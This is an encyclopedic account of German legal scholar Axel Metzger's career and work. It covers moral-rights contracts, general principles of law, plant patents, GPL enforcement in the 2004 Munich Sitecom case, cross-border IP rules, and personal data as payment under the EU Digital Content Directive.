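# Axel Metzger: career and work in German and European private law

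## Legal training, doctorate and university posts

Axel Metzger (born 1971) is a German legal scholar. Since 2014 he has held a chair for civil law and intellectual property law, with an emphasis on industrial property, at Humboldt University of Berlin. Civil law here means the law between private persons, which covers contracts, property, damages, family and inheritance. Its core is the German Civil Code (BGB). Industrial property is the part of intellectual property that includes patents, trade marks, designs and plant varieties, but not copyright. According to his faculty profile, Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Axel Metzger*, he has long worked on software licensing, added patents and plant variety rights from 2014, and more recently took up the law of data markets. He also advises on draft legislation and acts as an expert in court proceedings, and the German parliament has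 invited him to several hearings.

### Training and posts

Metzger studied law in Hamburg and at Paris I (Panthéon-Sorbonne) from 1993 to 1998 and took both German state examinations in Hamburg. The traditional German law course leads to a state examination rather than a university degree. Students sit the first examination after four or five years, then spend about two years in paid practical training with courts, prosecutors, public authorities and law firms before sitting the second. Passing the second qualifies them to become judges and is ordinarily required for admission to the bar. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin lists both examinations beside the years 1993–1998, but Metzger probably took the second after 1998, given the two years of training between them.

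Metzger then took his doctorate in copyright law at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and Paris II (Panthéon-Assas). The German National Library dates his Munich dissertation, *Rechtsgeschäfte über das Droit moral im deutschen und französischen Urheberrecht*, to 2001 and its publication as a book by C.H. Beck to 2002. The university's own entry, 1999–2002, seems to cover the whole doctorate, from the start of the work to publication, which German faculties generally require before a candidate can use the title.

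From 2001 to 2007 Metzger was a senior research fellow at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law in Hamburg, with a break in 2005–2006 for the LL.M., a one-year master's degree in law, at Harvard. He also taught at Hamburg from 2000 and at Hannover from 2002, according to OSADL's *Axel Metzger*, a speaker's biography from an industry cooperative for open-source software in machines. His writing from these years ranges well beyond copyright. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Publications*, the faculty's list of his work, includes articles on contracts for goods still to be manufactured and on time limits in consumer law, and a study of marine insurance written with Jürgen Basedow, one of the institute's directors.

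That breadth had a practical use. A German scholar who wants a professorship in law normally needs a *Habilitation*, a second major thesis and examination after the doctorate. The candidate submits the thesis to a faculty and defends his or her work before it in a lecture and discussion. If the professors approve, they confer the *venia legendi*, the permission to teach independently in the subjects that it names. This permission is not a job. The holder still has to win an appointment, by custom at a different university. Hamburg gave Metzger his in 2008, for civil law, business law and especially intellectual property, private international law and comparative law, and legal methodology. (Private international law decides which country's courts and which country's law govern a cross-border dispute.)

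The same year, Hannover appointed him to a chair at the university's Institute of Legal Informatics, which he held until 2014. It covered civil law, intellectual property, information technology law and private international law. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's profile *Prof. Dr. Axel Metzger, LL.M. (Harvard)*, he secured an endowed professorship for the Hannover institute from GRUR, the German Association for the Protection of Intellectual Property. He was a founding director of the Weizenbaum Institute, a research institute in Berlin, until March 2019. He was a visiting professor in Basel in 2011, at the Bucerius Law School in Hamburg in 2012 and, after moving to Berlin, at Tongji University in Shanghai in 2016. He also co-founded an institute for open-source law in 2000 and the journal JIPITEC in 2010.

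He was dean of the faculty in Berlin from 2022 to 2024. His staff directory entry, *Prof. Dr. Axel Metzger, LL.M. (Harvard)*, lists him as *Prodekan* (vice-dean) without giving a term.

### The doctoral thesis: contracts over moral rights

Moral rights (*droit moral* in French) are an author's personal rights in a work, as distinct from the rights to exploit it. German law sets them out mainly in sections 12 to 14 of the Copyright Act of 1965, which let the author decide whether and how to publish the work, insist on credit, and object to distortion. Metzger studied what happens when an author signs some of these rights away. The *Rechtsgeschäfte* in his title are legal transactions, which include transfers, licences, waivers and consents.

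A legal system has to decide which promises about moral rights bind an author, and how specific those promises must be. A film producer cannot work if the novelist may veto every cut, and a politician who pays a ghostwriter expects the ghostwriter to stay silent. But moral rights would not protect authors who could waive them in a standard contract, because publishers and broadcasters would ask for the waiver every time.

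Germany and France suit the comparison because their copyright laws start from different theories. German law is monistic. It treats copyright as a single right in which personal and economic interests are inseparable, so authors cannot sell the copyright during their lifetime and can only grant rights of use. French law is dualistic. *Authors' Moral Rights after Death*, an article in the *Vienna Law Review*, describes this model as one in which exploitation rights and personality rights exist side by side, so that different people may hold them. The economic rights can be sold, but the moral right is perpetual and inalienable under the French Intellectual Property Code. The American legal scholar Thomas F. Cotter traces the French division between alienable and inalienable rights to the German jurist Josef Kohler.

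Both countries formally forbid the outright sale of moral rights, for different reasons, but both need to allow some agreements about them. Section 39 of the German Copyright Act already let the parties agree on changes to the work, its title or the author's credit. In 2002, the year Metzger's book came out, the German legislature reformed the law of authors' contracts and stated expressly that transactions of the kind covered by section 39 are permissible. In 2003 Metzger published an article on moral-rights contracts under the new law, again comparing German law with French law.

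He also annotated French judgments on the point. One note, from 2004, is titled "No global waiver of moral rights", which is what the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, had ruled. In a 2005 essay he examined the issue at the European level, where the EU had harmonised large parts of copyright but left moral rights to the member states. In 2013 he wrote a chapter on whether ghostwriting agreements are lawful and how far they are binding.

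In *Besprechungen*, a set of book reviews, the reviewer of Stefanie Matanovic's later thesis on moral rights named ten people who had already written dissertations on the subject, including Metzger, and found its popularity hard to reconcile with its comparatively small role in judicial practice. The remark concerns doctoral research on the subject as a whole rather than Metzger's book. The small role may be partly because authors and publishers settle most moral rights questions in contracts, and few contracts reach a judge.

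### *Extra legem, intra ius*

The title of Metzger's habilitation thesis, *Extra legem, intra ius*, is Latin for "outside the statute, within the law". It describes a judge who must decide a case that no written rule covers. Courts in this position often invoke a "general principle of law". The European Court of Justice has done so since the 1950s to interpret Community law and fill its gaps. In the thesis, which Mohr Siebeck published in 2009 as a book of more than 600 pages, Metzger asked how anyone can establish that such a principle exists and what makes it binding. He examined these questions in national private law, European law, uniform treaties such as the UN sales convention, and the *lex mercatoria*, the commercial norms that arbitrators apply across borders.

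Metzger (2012) later explained this position in *General Principles of Law*, an entry in the *Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law*. He defines a general principle by its origin, as a legal standard reached by generalising from existing legal rules. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead distinguishes rules, which apply in an all-or-nothing fashion, from principles, which have more or less weight. Metzger finds that distinction rather artificial in private law. Under his own definition, even a very broad norm may not be a general principle. Section 812 of the BGB, which obliges anyone who has received something without legal ground to give it back, does not qualify because it is one of the code's basic norms and not a generalisation from others.

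A lawyer may generalise from the rules of a single legal system. The BGB holds a person to the announcement that someone else is his or her agent, even if the agent has no authority. In certain cases, it also protects the buyer of a claim that does not exist. German courts have derived a wider liability for legal appearances from these provisions and apply it to situations the code does not mention, such as the transfer of mortgages. A lawyer may also generalise from the laws of several countries, as the European Court of Justice did when it recognised human rights as part of Community law based on what the member states had in common. Legal history is another source. The French Civil Code allowed the suspension of limitation periods only where a statute provided for it, but the French courts relied on an old Latin maxim to suspend them for people who were unable to sue.

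Particular rules cannot prove a general one, however many there are. Philosophers have discussed this problem since Bacon and Hume without agreeing on a solution. Metzger does not claim to solve it, but he takes some working guidelines from the debate. Every principle remains open to exceptions and counter-arguments. Moving from the rules to a principle always requires an extra premise, often a moral or constitutional one, which the lawyer must state openly. The lawyer does not need a large number of rules or countries, because a close comparison of a few, with attention to their differences, can support a principle better than a long list.

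Metzger argues that even a well-made generalisation is not yet law, because otherwise any professor's speculation with some basis in the statutes could claim to bind the courts. He therefore adds a second condition, that legal practice must recognise the principle, either because courts enforce it or because parties act on it. Consistent with this, his companion entry in the same encyclopedia, *Sources of European Private Law* (2012), describes the continental consensus that scholars may propose law but cannot make it. Principles taken from foreign law or from history have less support in the statutes of the system concerned, and he lets the experience of those other systems compensate for this.

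The second condition causes some trouble when a principle is new. The first court to apply the principle has no earlier judgment to cite, and unless the parties were already living by it, the court turns it into law by the decision that relies on it. Something like this happened in *Mangold* (2005). German law let employers give older workers fixed-term contracts without any special reason. The Court of Justice held this incompatible with an unwritten European principle against age discrimination, although Germany still had time to implement the directive on the subject. The Court cited international treaties and the constitutional traditions of the member states, but critics replied that hardly any national constitution mentioned age.

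Four years later, in *Audiolux*, minority shareholders of the broadcaster RTL wanted the terms that a large shareholder had received for its stake, but the same court refused to recognise a general principle of equal treatment among shareholders. Metzger (2011) compared the two cases in *Allgemeine Rechtsgrundsätze in Europa* and pointed out that several European directives and recommendations did mention such a principle. The Court had thus recognised a principle in the earlier case with little support in its sources, but declined to do so in *Audiolux* despite having written material to work with. In *General Principles of European Private Law and Interest Analysis*, Basedow agreed that the Court proceeds by induction in both judgments, and noted how far they diverge in method and outcome. Insofar as both use induction, the cases support Metzger's account of what judges do. They also show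 that induction alone does not determine the result, so much depends on the extra premises he wants judges to disclose.

In that article, Metzger stated his premise that freedom of contract comes first and that a duty to treat people equally is an exception that needs justification. He would accept such a duty where the market fails, as it may in employment or housing; where the discrimination rests on prejudice, especially racial prejudice; and where compelling policy reasons require protection, as for pregnant women looking for work.

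Constanze Semmelmann reviewed *Extra legem, intra ius* for the *Common Market Law Review*, Ernst A. Kramer for a journal of European private law, and Wolfgang Pöggeler for a legal history journal.

### Patents and plant varieties

The focus of his chair in Berlin led Metzger to work more on patents, and within patent law on plants. He joined GRUR's committee on plant breeding, edited a volume on the legal protection of plant breeding in 2014 and, with Herbert Zech, published a commentary of nearly a thousand pages on plant variety law in 2016. UPOV, the international union that administers the treaty on plant varieties, lists intellectual property in plants as a special focus of his research in its biography *Axel Metzger*.

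Throughout this work, he asks whether patents and plant variety rights should exclude each other or may accumulate, a question he put in the title of a 2014 chapter. The two rights restrict competitors differently. A plant variety right covers one variety, such as a tomato with a stable set of characteristics, but other breeders may cross that tomato with their own plants and, as a rule, sell the resulting plants. A patent covers an invention, such as a trait that makes plants resistant to a disease. German patent law lets breeders use the patented material to develop a new variety, but they need a licence to market that variety if it still contains the invention.

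European patent law bars patents on plant varieties to keep patents and plant variety rights separate, but an inventor may still patent a plant if the invention is not technically confined to a single variety. The resistant tomato can therefore fall under both rights at once, and the patent may then block breeding that variety law is meant to keep open. Those who favour accumulation argue that the patent rewards a technical contribution that variety law does not cover. Small breeders in particular have reason to object, since each new variety may contain traits patented by several owners.

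The dispute intensified in 2015, when the highest board of the European Patent Office allowed patents on tomatoes and broccoli produced by conventional crossing and selection. Metzger responded with an article on the scope of such patents and a short comment titled "Legal Positivists at Work". In 2017 the office's member states changed the rules to exclude such plants, and the following year he and Marvin Bartels examined how the change affected the validity and scope of plant patents. The board accepted the exclusion in 2020, but not for patents granted or applications filed before the July 2017 change.

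He and Zech then wrote a chapter on innovative plants, published in 2023, that treats the two systems together. UPOV's later biography, *Axel Metzger*, describes his focus more broadly as patent law in biotechnology, and his recent titles fit that description. In 2024 he published on the gene-editing method CRISPR/Cas9, on compulsory patent licences in a crisis and on the first year of case law from Europe's Unified Patent Court.

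## Open-source licences, cross-border disputes and legal networks

Metzger began working on software licences before his doctorate and before his work on plants. In 1999 he and Till Jaeger published "Open Source Software und deutsches Urheberrecht", an article on how German copyright law treats open-source licences. These licences let anyone use, change and pass on a program, often on conditions such as disclosing the source code, which is the program as programmers write it. Metzger published an article in English under the same title in 2001.

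According to OSADL, he co-founded ifrOSS, a private institute for legal questions about free and open-source software, in 2000 and became one of its managers. He wrote the parts on liability, warranty and applicable law for the institute's 2005 commentary on the GNU General Public License (GPL), the licence of the Linux kernel. His handbook with Jaeger grew from 228 pages in its first edition (2002) to 394 in its fifth, *Open Source Software* (2020), the latest edition in Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's list of his publications.

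Metzger argued in *Innovation in der Open Source Community* (2008) that free software relies on property rights, even though people often contrast it with "proprietary" software. In his view, only intellectual property rights allow developers to impose duties on the other people who develop and distribute a program. Copyright law forbids anyone to copy or change software without permission, and the licence grants that permission on terms, so the argument depends on what happens when someone ignores them.

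### The Munich judgment of 2004

Harald Welte was the chief maintainer of netfilter/iptables, the Linux firewall software, which its developers offered under version 2 of the GPL. In 2004 he found it in the firmware of a wireless router. The German subsidiary of a Dutch network-equipment group was listed as the contact on the website offering the firmware for download. Welte had written two of the firmware's modules entirely himself. The published judgment omits the company's name, but the developers' notice, *netfilter/iptables project enforces GPL via preliminary injunction against Sitecom* (2004), identifies it as Sitecom.

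Welte sent Sitecom a formal warning on 18 March, applied for a preliminary injunction on 1 April and obtained it the next day. Sitecom objected, but the court upheld the injunction after a hearing on 19 May. The District Court of Munich I's *Judgment* (2004) sets out how German law enforces the GPL.

The court first considered the GPL's conditions for distributing a program in object code, the form a machine can run. A company may do so if it passes on the licence text and supplies the source code or a written offer to supply it. The court treated these conditions as standard business terms, which bind the other side under the BGB only if they have become part of the contract and are not unfair. It had no doubt that they had become part of any contract with Sitecom, because the project's website referred to them and anyone could look them up. It saw no problem with the official text existing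 only in English, at least between developers and a commercial software business, but did not say whether a consumer could object.

The breach was easy to establish because, until at least 18 May, the download site did not mention the GPL, reproduce its text or provide the source code. EDRi's *German ruling against violation of GPL software license* (2004) also reported that Sitecom had not offered the source code.

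The difficult question was whether Sitecom lost its licence through the breach. Section 31 of the German Copyright Act lets an author limit a licence by territory, time or content. But the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treats a limit on distribution as binding on everyone only if it marks off a customary form of use that is technically and economically distinct. Selling a novel in paperback is such a form, but distributing a program with its source code is not. The Munich court cited Metzger and Jaeger's 1999 article on this point. If the duty to supply source code were only a contractual promise, Sitecom would have broken a contract but kept its licence.

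The two authors had proposed a solution to this. Section 158 of the BGB lets parties make a transaction subject to a resolutory condition, an event that automatically ends the transaction's effect. On this reading, everyone who accepts the GPL receives a licence that lapses if they break its terms. Clause 4 of the GPL expressly provides for the same result.

The court accepted this construction but recognised its main weakness, which was that parties could use conditions to get around section 31, which keeps licences marketable. In a chain of sales, one company's breach could leave every later buyer without rights. The court thought the danger small here because the GPL preserves the licences of third parties who comply with it, and an infringer can regain the licence by accepting and following the terms. It admitted that someone who buys a copy made after the licence has lapsed buys from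 a seller with no right to sell, but said that such a buyer can always get a licence directly from the author.

Once the licence had lapsed, distribution was an ordinary copyright infringement, and section 97 of the Copyright Act entitled Welte to an injunction. Sitecom argued that its Dutch parent ran the website. The court replied that the German pages named only the subsidiary, which had at least contributed to the infringement. The injunction prohibited Sitecom from distributing netfilter/iptables unless it referred to the GPL, attached its text and made the source code available free of any licence fee. Sitecom could still sell the router if it met these conditions. Welte had also claimed a breach of his right to credit, one of the moral rights discussed in Metzger's doctoral thesis, but the court based its decision on the exploitation rights.

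A company in Sitecom's position might argue that the GPL itself is unfair. The court suggested that this could backfire, because without valid terms there may be no licence, and any use would be illegal. It did not decide the point, and elsewhere in the judgment it considered that an invalid termination clause might leave the author with only contractual claims.

Metzger wrote a case note on the judgment in the same year, commenting on a court that had adopted his own proposal. The judgment did not bind other courts because it came from a court of first instance in interim proceedings, but others reached similar results. *Second Injunction Enforcing GPL Issued in Germany*, by the law firm WilmerHale, covers a further case. Metzger also edited *Free and Open Source Software (FOSS) and other Alternative License Models* (2015), a comparative volume. The publisher's description of it refers to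 courts in several jurisdictions that had confirmed the core features of such licences. Version 3 of the GPL, which Metzger and Jaeger analysed in 2008, made the loss of the licence less harsh. A first-time infringer who corrects the violation within 30 days of the copyright holder's notice regains the licence permanently.

### One infringement, many countries

The Munich court also had to decide which country's law applied. An American foundation had written the GPL, an Australian had started the software project, and Sitecom's parent was Dutch. The court used German law to decide whether Sitecom held a licence with effect against everyone, and left open whether another country's law might govern purely contractual questions. Metzger had been working on such questions of private international law at the Max Planck Institute in Hamburg since 2001.

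Cross-border copyright disputes are hard because an author has a separate right in each country, and each country's law determines what infringes it. A company that puts a program on a website makes it available in nearly every country at once. Article 8 of the EU's Rome II Regulation, which has applied since 2009, requires courts to use the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. An author who wants damages for downloads in forty countries therefore has to rely on forty laws. Metzger and Jürgen Basedow discussed the draft of this article in 2004, and Metzger wrote a commentary on the final version in 2019.

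The claimant must also find a court with jurisdiction. Under EU rules, the courts of the defendant's home country can rule on all the damage. Copyright claimants who sue in another country where damage occurred can recover only for the damage in that country. This protects defendants from having to answer a worldwide claim in a distant court. But an author whose opponent lives in a country with slow or hostile courts may have to sue many times over a single upload.

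The European Max Planck Group on Conflict of Laws in Intellectual Property (CLIP) drafted model rules for such cases. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's profile of Metzger, he worked on the project from 2004 to 2011, and an innovation fund of the Max Planck Society financed it. Oxford University Press published the CLIP Principles with a commentary in 2013.

The Principles keep the country-by-country approach as the general rule and relax it for media such as the internet. If an infringement arguably takes place in every country where people can receive the signal, Article 3:603 allows the court to apply only the law of the country most closely connected to the infringement as a whole. To identify that country, the court looks at where the infringer lives or does business, where the main acts took place and where the harm was substantial.

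Applying one law to the whole world could make an act that is lawful in one country an infringement under the law of another. The same article therefore allows either party to prove that the law of a particular country differs on an essential point. The court must then apply that law as well or, if this would lead to inconsistent judgments, take the difference into account in the remedy. The rule simplifies a case most when neither party raises such differences, but a well-funded defendant can still require the court to consider many laws by proving them.

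The CLIP rules on jurisdiction are similarly cautious. A court at a place of infringement can normally rule only on infringement in its own territory. In online cases, Article 2:203 lets it rule on the whole infringement if the activity has no substantial effect in the infringer's home country and either substantial acts took place in the court's country or the harm there is substantial in relation to the whole.

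Metzger was a member of the group and wrote the commentary on nine of the articles. Two concern jurisdiction: agreements on which court should hear a case (2:301) and defendants who appear without objecting to the court (2:302). Six concern contracts: the parties' freedom to choose the law (3:501), the law that applies if they choose none (3:502), formal validity (3:504), consent and material validity (3:505), the scope of the law of the contract (3:506), and transfers by operation of law and compulsory licences (3:507). The last, 3:701, covers exceptions to protection and whether a person can waive them. Metzger also discussed the Principles' rules on applicable law in a 2010 chapter subtitled "A pragmatic Revaluation of Territoriality".

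The contract rules matter for open-source software because the GPL does not name a governing law. Under Article 3:502, a court applies the law of the country most closely connected with the contract, but that country is hard to identify when hundreds of contributors live in different places. In 2013 Metzger published an article on whether drafters of open-source licences should write a version for each legal system or a single text for all of them.

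The Kyoto Guidelines came from a more international group, a committee of the International Law Association. Metzger was the committee's co-rapporteur, one of the officers who organise the drafting. The association adopted the Guidelines at its Kyoto conference in late 2020, and the committee published them with comments in 2021. Their approach to worldwide infringements is similar. The court may apply the law or laws with an especially close connection to the infringement as a whole, but a party may show that the law of a particular country leads to a different result.

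Metzger commented on three of the Guidelines. Guideline 3 makes the defendant's home courts the general place to sue and gives them power over claims from every country. Guideline 4 deals with jurisdiction over licences and transfers, and Guideline 6 with payments that a statute prescribes for the use of works.

Neither text binds a court, because scholars wrote both and no parliament enacted them or states agreed on them in a treaty. A German court has to apply Rome II, which contains no exception for online infringements and does not let the parties agree on a different law. It could not use Article 3:603 to replace forty laws with one, even if that seemed sensible. The drafters can only hope to persuade legislators, arbitrators and judges whose own rules leave a gap. Metzger's habilitation thesis takes the same position on what scholars can propose.

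### A journal and a conciliation office

The Guidelines appeared in JIPITEC, the open-access *Journal of Intellectual Property, Information Technology and E-Commerce Law*. Metzger has been a founding editor since 2010, and preparations for the journal started in 2009 with support from the German Research Foundation (DFG).

Metzger has used the journal to intervene in current disputes as well as to publish longer research. His primer on the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a planned treaty on enforcing intellectual property, appeared in the first volume with the subtitle "What Europeans should fear". In 2011 the journal published a critical opinion on the treaty that he wrote with other European academics. The European Parliament rejected the treaty in 2012.

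Metzger's other practical project is the conciliation office of the German Association for Law and Informatics (DGRI), which handles disputes over failed IT projects, for example when a company refuses to pay for software it considers unfinished. A neutral third party helps the two sides reach a settlement and may propose one, but they can reject it. This can suit a customer and a supplier who still need each other to complete the system. Metzger heads the office, according to the Weizenbaum profile, and Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's research database lists it as a project of his that began in March 2015 and is planned to end in June 2026.

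In *Zur Effizienz der Schlichtung im IT-Bereich* (2017), Metzger and Urs Albrecht Klein evaluated the conciliation office's case files since 1991 to find out how efficient the procedure is. The files cover only parties who agreed to try conciliation, and these parties were probably readier to settle than those who went straight to court. Metzger was also helping to run the service he was studying.

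He later looked for new uses for the office. An EU regulation requires larger online platforms to name at least two mediators for disputes with the businesses that sell through them. Metzger, Vetter and Witte's *Art. 12 der neuen EU-P2B-Verordnung* (2020) deals with naming conciliation offices for this purpose. In 2021 he and Zora Witte proposed IT conciliation to relieve the backlog of court cases from the pandemic.

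### Roles in legal associations

Metzger's positions in professional bodies involve very different amounts of responsibility, so the table separates memberships from offices, advice and authorship. The Weizenbaum profile does not date the roles it lists, but the latest publications on it are from 2020, so "about 2020" means that he held a role around then, not that it began then.

| Body | Role | Date |
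|---|---|---|
| GRUR | Office-holder: chair of the scientific committee | About 2020 |
| GRUR | Member: expert committees on data law and on copyright and publishing law | About 2020 |
| GRUR | Member: special committee on plant breeding | 2016 |
| European Copyright Society | Member | About 2020 |
| European Copyright Society | Co-author: opinion on sound sampling; comment on Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive | 2019; 2020 |
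| European Law Institute | Member | About 2020 |
| European Law Institute | Adviser: advisory committee for the *Principles for a Data Economy* | April 2021 |

The date for the plant breeding committee comes from UPOV's 2016 seminar biography. GRUR brings together lawyers, judges, companies and academics, and its expert committees comment on draft laws and court cases in their fields.

The European Copyright Society is a group of copyright scholars that publishes joint opinions. Metzger was among several scholars who wrote its opinion on *Pelham*, a European Court of Justice case about the sampling of a two-second rhythm sequence from a Kraftwerk recording. He and Martin Senftleben wrote the comment on Article 17, which makes large upload platforms liable for what their users post. The Society has since published an opinion on generative AI.

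The European Law Institute, which drafts model rules and proposals for European law, worked with its older counterpart, the American Law Institute, on the *Principles for a Data Economy* (2023). The text contains forty principles on contracts about data, rights in data and the protection of third parties. Like the CLIP Principles, they are not binding. The final part covers disputes that involve several countries, and one of its principles addresses the relevance of where the data is stored.

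The two reporters, Neil Cohen of Brooklyn Law School and Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna, wrote the text. Metzger was one of 28 people on the European advisory committee in April 2021, together with Herbert Zech, his co-author on plant variety law. Committee members discussed successive drafts with the reporters from 2018 onwards. The American institute adopted the Principles in May 2021 and the European institute in September. In their preface, the reporters mention guidance from the meetings with advisers but do not link any of the forty principles to a particular adviser.

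## Paying with personal data and the Digital Content Directive

Metzger's work on data contracts starts from the fact that people usually pay no money to use a search engine or a social network. The company earns its income from what it learns about its users, mostly by selling advertising. Lawyers disagree about whether the user and the company have a contract and, if they do, whether personal data is the price.

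When a free photo-storage service loses its users' pictures, users without a contract have to rely on tort law, which generally requires fault and does not oblige the company to keep the service working. If the service is a gift, they are hardly better off, because section 521 of the BGB makes a donor liable only for intent and gross negligence. But if the users have paid with their data, the company owes them a working service, and they have the usual remedies when it fails.

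In his 2016 article "Dienst gegen Daten: Ein synallagmatischer Vertrag" ("Service for data: a synallagmatic contract"), Metzger argued that such users do pay. In a synallagmatic, or reciprocal, contract, each side promises something in order to get what the other promises, as in a sale. On this view, personal data is the counter-performance, which the user gives in exchange for the service. In 2017 he published a shorter English article in JIPITEC on the parties' rights and duties.

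He pursued the idea as a founding director of the Weizenbaum Institute, a joint project of five universities and two research institutes funded by the federal research ministry. His research group there was called "Data as a means of payment". In March 2018, the *Statement on the proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament* (Metzger, Efroni et al., 2018) set out the group members' position on the EU's planned rules for digital content.

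### A user joins a social network

A social network's terms of use describe the service and how the network will use personal data. Metzger treats these terms as an offer, which someone who opens an account accepts by using the service. The user does not have to notify the network of this acceptance, because section 151 of the BGB makes notice unnecessary where custom does not call for it or the other side has waived it. Section 157 requires courts to interpret contracts according to good faith and customary practice, so courts consider how a reasonable observer would understand the user's conduct, even if the user never thought about contracts. In return for the service, the user provides data and permission to use it.

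A search engine is a harder case, because people can search without having an account or seeing the terms. German courts distinguish a contract from a mere favour by asking whether the circumstances show an intention to be legally bound, and they give weight to the economic interests at stake. The search company has such an interest, but it is less obvious that a person looking up a train time intends to enter into a contract.

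The argument is stronger if users know about the exchange, and Metzger supports this with a figure of 67% from a 2014 survey by DIVSI, a German institute for trust and security on the internet. Its pollsters questioned 1,002 internet users aged 14 and over. Asafu-Adjei, Jarzombek and colleagues reported in *DIVSI Magazin* (2014) that 75% were aware that they usually pay for free online services with their personal data.

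On either figure, most users knew roughly what was happening, which bears on how a reasonable observer would understand their conduct. According to Asafu-Adjei and colleagues, however, 80% firmly rejected making money from users' data, and 86% wanted the law to ban deals in data. Disapproval does not prevent a contract, since people also sign leases at rents they consider outrageous. A more serious problem is that about three quarters found the terms too long and complicated to follow, and most users skimmed them or did not read them at all. They knew they were paying with data, but not how much or who would receive it. This may be enough for acceptance under the BGB, because standard terms can bind people who have not read them, but it is hardly enough for the informed consent that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required since 2018.

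### The user withdraws consent

The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, and for advertising profiles this is often the user's consent, which must be freely given. Under Article 7(4), an assessment of whether consent is free must take particular account of whether a company makes a contract conditional on consent to data use that is not necessary for the contract. A social network can technically run without advertising profiles. If data counts as the price, the network could argue that it needs the data just as a shop needs its customers' money, but any company could then escape the rule by declaring the data it wants to be the price.

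In 2023, the European Court of Justice did not accept such an argument in a case between Facebook's parent company Meta and the German competition authority. It held that users must be free to refuse data processing that the contract does not require without giving up the service entirely. Meta may offer them an equivalent service without that processing, if necessary for an appropriate fee.

Consent also differs from an ordinary payment because Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets users withdraw it at any time, although earlier processing remains lawful. Suppose the user in the example withdraws consent to the use of personal data for advertising but wants to keep the account. A buyer who stops paying instalments breaks the contract, and the seller can sue for the money or claim damages. If the network could do the same, withdrawing consent would be expensive and many users would not dare to. If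 withdrawal had no effect on the contract, the network would have to keep providing the service without receiving what it had bargained for.

Metzger and colleagues argued that the right to withdraw does not rule out a contract over personal data. They also wanted EU law to allow national contract law to give businesses remedies in suitable cases, provided that the remedies were compatible with data protection law.

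Since 2022, section 327q of the BGB has settled what happens to a consumer contract when the user withdraws consent. The contract remains valid. The network may end a continuing contract without notice only if, given the data it may still use and the interests of both sides, it cannot reasonably be expected to carry on until the agreed end or the end of the notice period. It cannot claim damages from the user for the loss of the data.

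The user can withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time and at worst loses the service. This fits awkwardly with the idea of a reciprocal contract, in which each side can normally hold the other to its promise. The parties exchange data for a service while the consent lasts, but the user's obligation is much weaker than an ordinary debt.

### The directive from 2015 to 2019

The European Commission proposed the Digital Content Directive on 9 December 2015, after a broader attempt to harmonise European sales law had failed. The Commission wanted common rules on what consumers can demand when digital content or services do not work. The Commission's draft also covered consumers who actively provided "counter-performance other than money", in the form of personal or other data. It reasoned that if the rules protected only consumers who pay money, businesses would have an unjustified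 incentive to ask for data instead.

In March 2017 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU institutions on data protection, welcomed the aim of protecting people who use ostensibly free services but rejected the comparison of personal data with money. In its view, personal data cannot be a commodity because data protection is a fundamental right. It accepted that a market for personal data might exist, just as there is "a market for live human organs", but thought that legislators should not endorse such a market.

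The other two institutions involved in the legislation became more cautious. The Council, which represents the member states, avoided the word "counter-performance" in its June 2017 version. In November the European Parliament removed it from the central article. Parliament still described data as counter-performance in one amendment to the recitals, the explanatory statements at the start of a directive, but stated in another that personal data cannot be compared to a price.

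While the European Parliament, Council and Commission were negotiating the final text, Metzger and colleagues asked them to keep the term "counter-performance" for personal data. They replied to the European Data Protection Supervisor that a right can protect someone's personality and also have monetary value, as authors' rights and publicity rights do. Metzger's doctoral thesis had dealt with a similar problem in authors' contracts over their moral rights. The group also pointed out that the GDPR would take priority over the directive, so recognising contracts in which people provide personal data would not weaken data protection. It thought data protection law could not eliminate the market for personal data anyway.

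The comparison with authors' rights is limited because an author who licenses a novel to a publisher cannot normally take the licence back at will, while a user can withdraw consent the next day. The Supervisor also worried about what legislators would appear to approve, and a rule giving priority to the GDPR does not remove that concern. Metzger and colleagues conceded that the term might signal acceptance of a trade in personal data. They considered the alternative worse, because consumers who pay with data would have less protection than those who pay with money, and each member state would decide how much. *Data as counter-performance*, a conference paper from the same debate, tried to reconcile the two positions by treating the directive as another means of protecting personal data.

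The Commission's draft did not cover data that a company collects without the consumer actively supplying it, such as an IP address or information from a cookie, even one the consumer has accepted. A committee of the Parliament had warned that this would reward companies for not asking for consent. In *Data-Related Aspects of the Digital Content Directive*, the version of the group's statement published in JIPITEC, Metzger, Efroni and colleagues (2018) likewise called for the directive to cover such data too. They also wanted to include non-personal data, partly because companies can anonymise personal data after receiving it, and the parties would then have to argue about which category it belongs to.

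A company may sell a smart device at cost or give it away because it wants the data people generate by using it. The planned directive on the sale of goods covered only goods that consumers buy for money, so the group wanted the Digital Content Directive to cover the software inside devices too. The table below compares the main positions with the final text.

| Issue | Commission, 2015 | Council, 2017 | Parliament, 2017 | Metzger and colleagues, 2018 | Directive, 2019 |
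|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term "counter-performance" | Yes | No | Not in the central article | Keep it | No |
| Non-personal data as payment | Yes | No | Not in the central article | Include it | No |
| Data collected passively | No | Mostly no, but states may include it | Yes | Include it | Not if the company collects only metadata, but states may include it |
| Software inside goods | No, if it is only a subordinate part | No | Yes | Include it | Separate directive for goods sold with digital elements |

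The EU published the final text, Directive (EU) 2019/770, on 22 May 2019. Its provision on scope no longer contained the words "counter-performance", "actively" or "any other data". The group had asked for the deletion of "actively", but the Council and the Parliament had already left it out in 2017. Recital 24 contains the Supervisor's phrase that personal data cannot be a commodity, but also requires contractual remedies for the consumers concerned.

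The directive applies if a consumer provides personal data in exchange for digital content or a digital service. Efroni (2020) explains in *Gaps and Opportunities* that it does not apply if the company uses the data only to supply the service or only to comply with legal requirements. A navigation app that uses a driver's location only to give directions therefore does not receive payment in data, but one that also uses it for advertising does. Efroni was a member of Metzger's group and a co-author of the 2018 statement.

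The directive harmonises, among other things, the company's duty to supply the service, the quality of the service and the consumer's remedies. Member states may not offer consumers more or less protection on harmonised matters unless the directive allows them to. As Efroni points out, the formation, validity and legal classification of contracts remain questions for national law. The directive also leaves the consequences of withdrawing consent to the member states. It was therefore still up to German law whether the person using the search engine has a contract and whether that contract is reciprocal.

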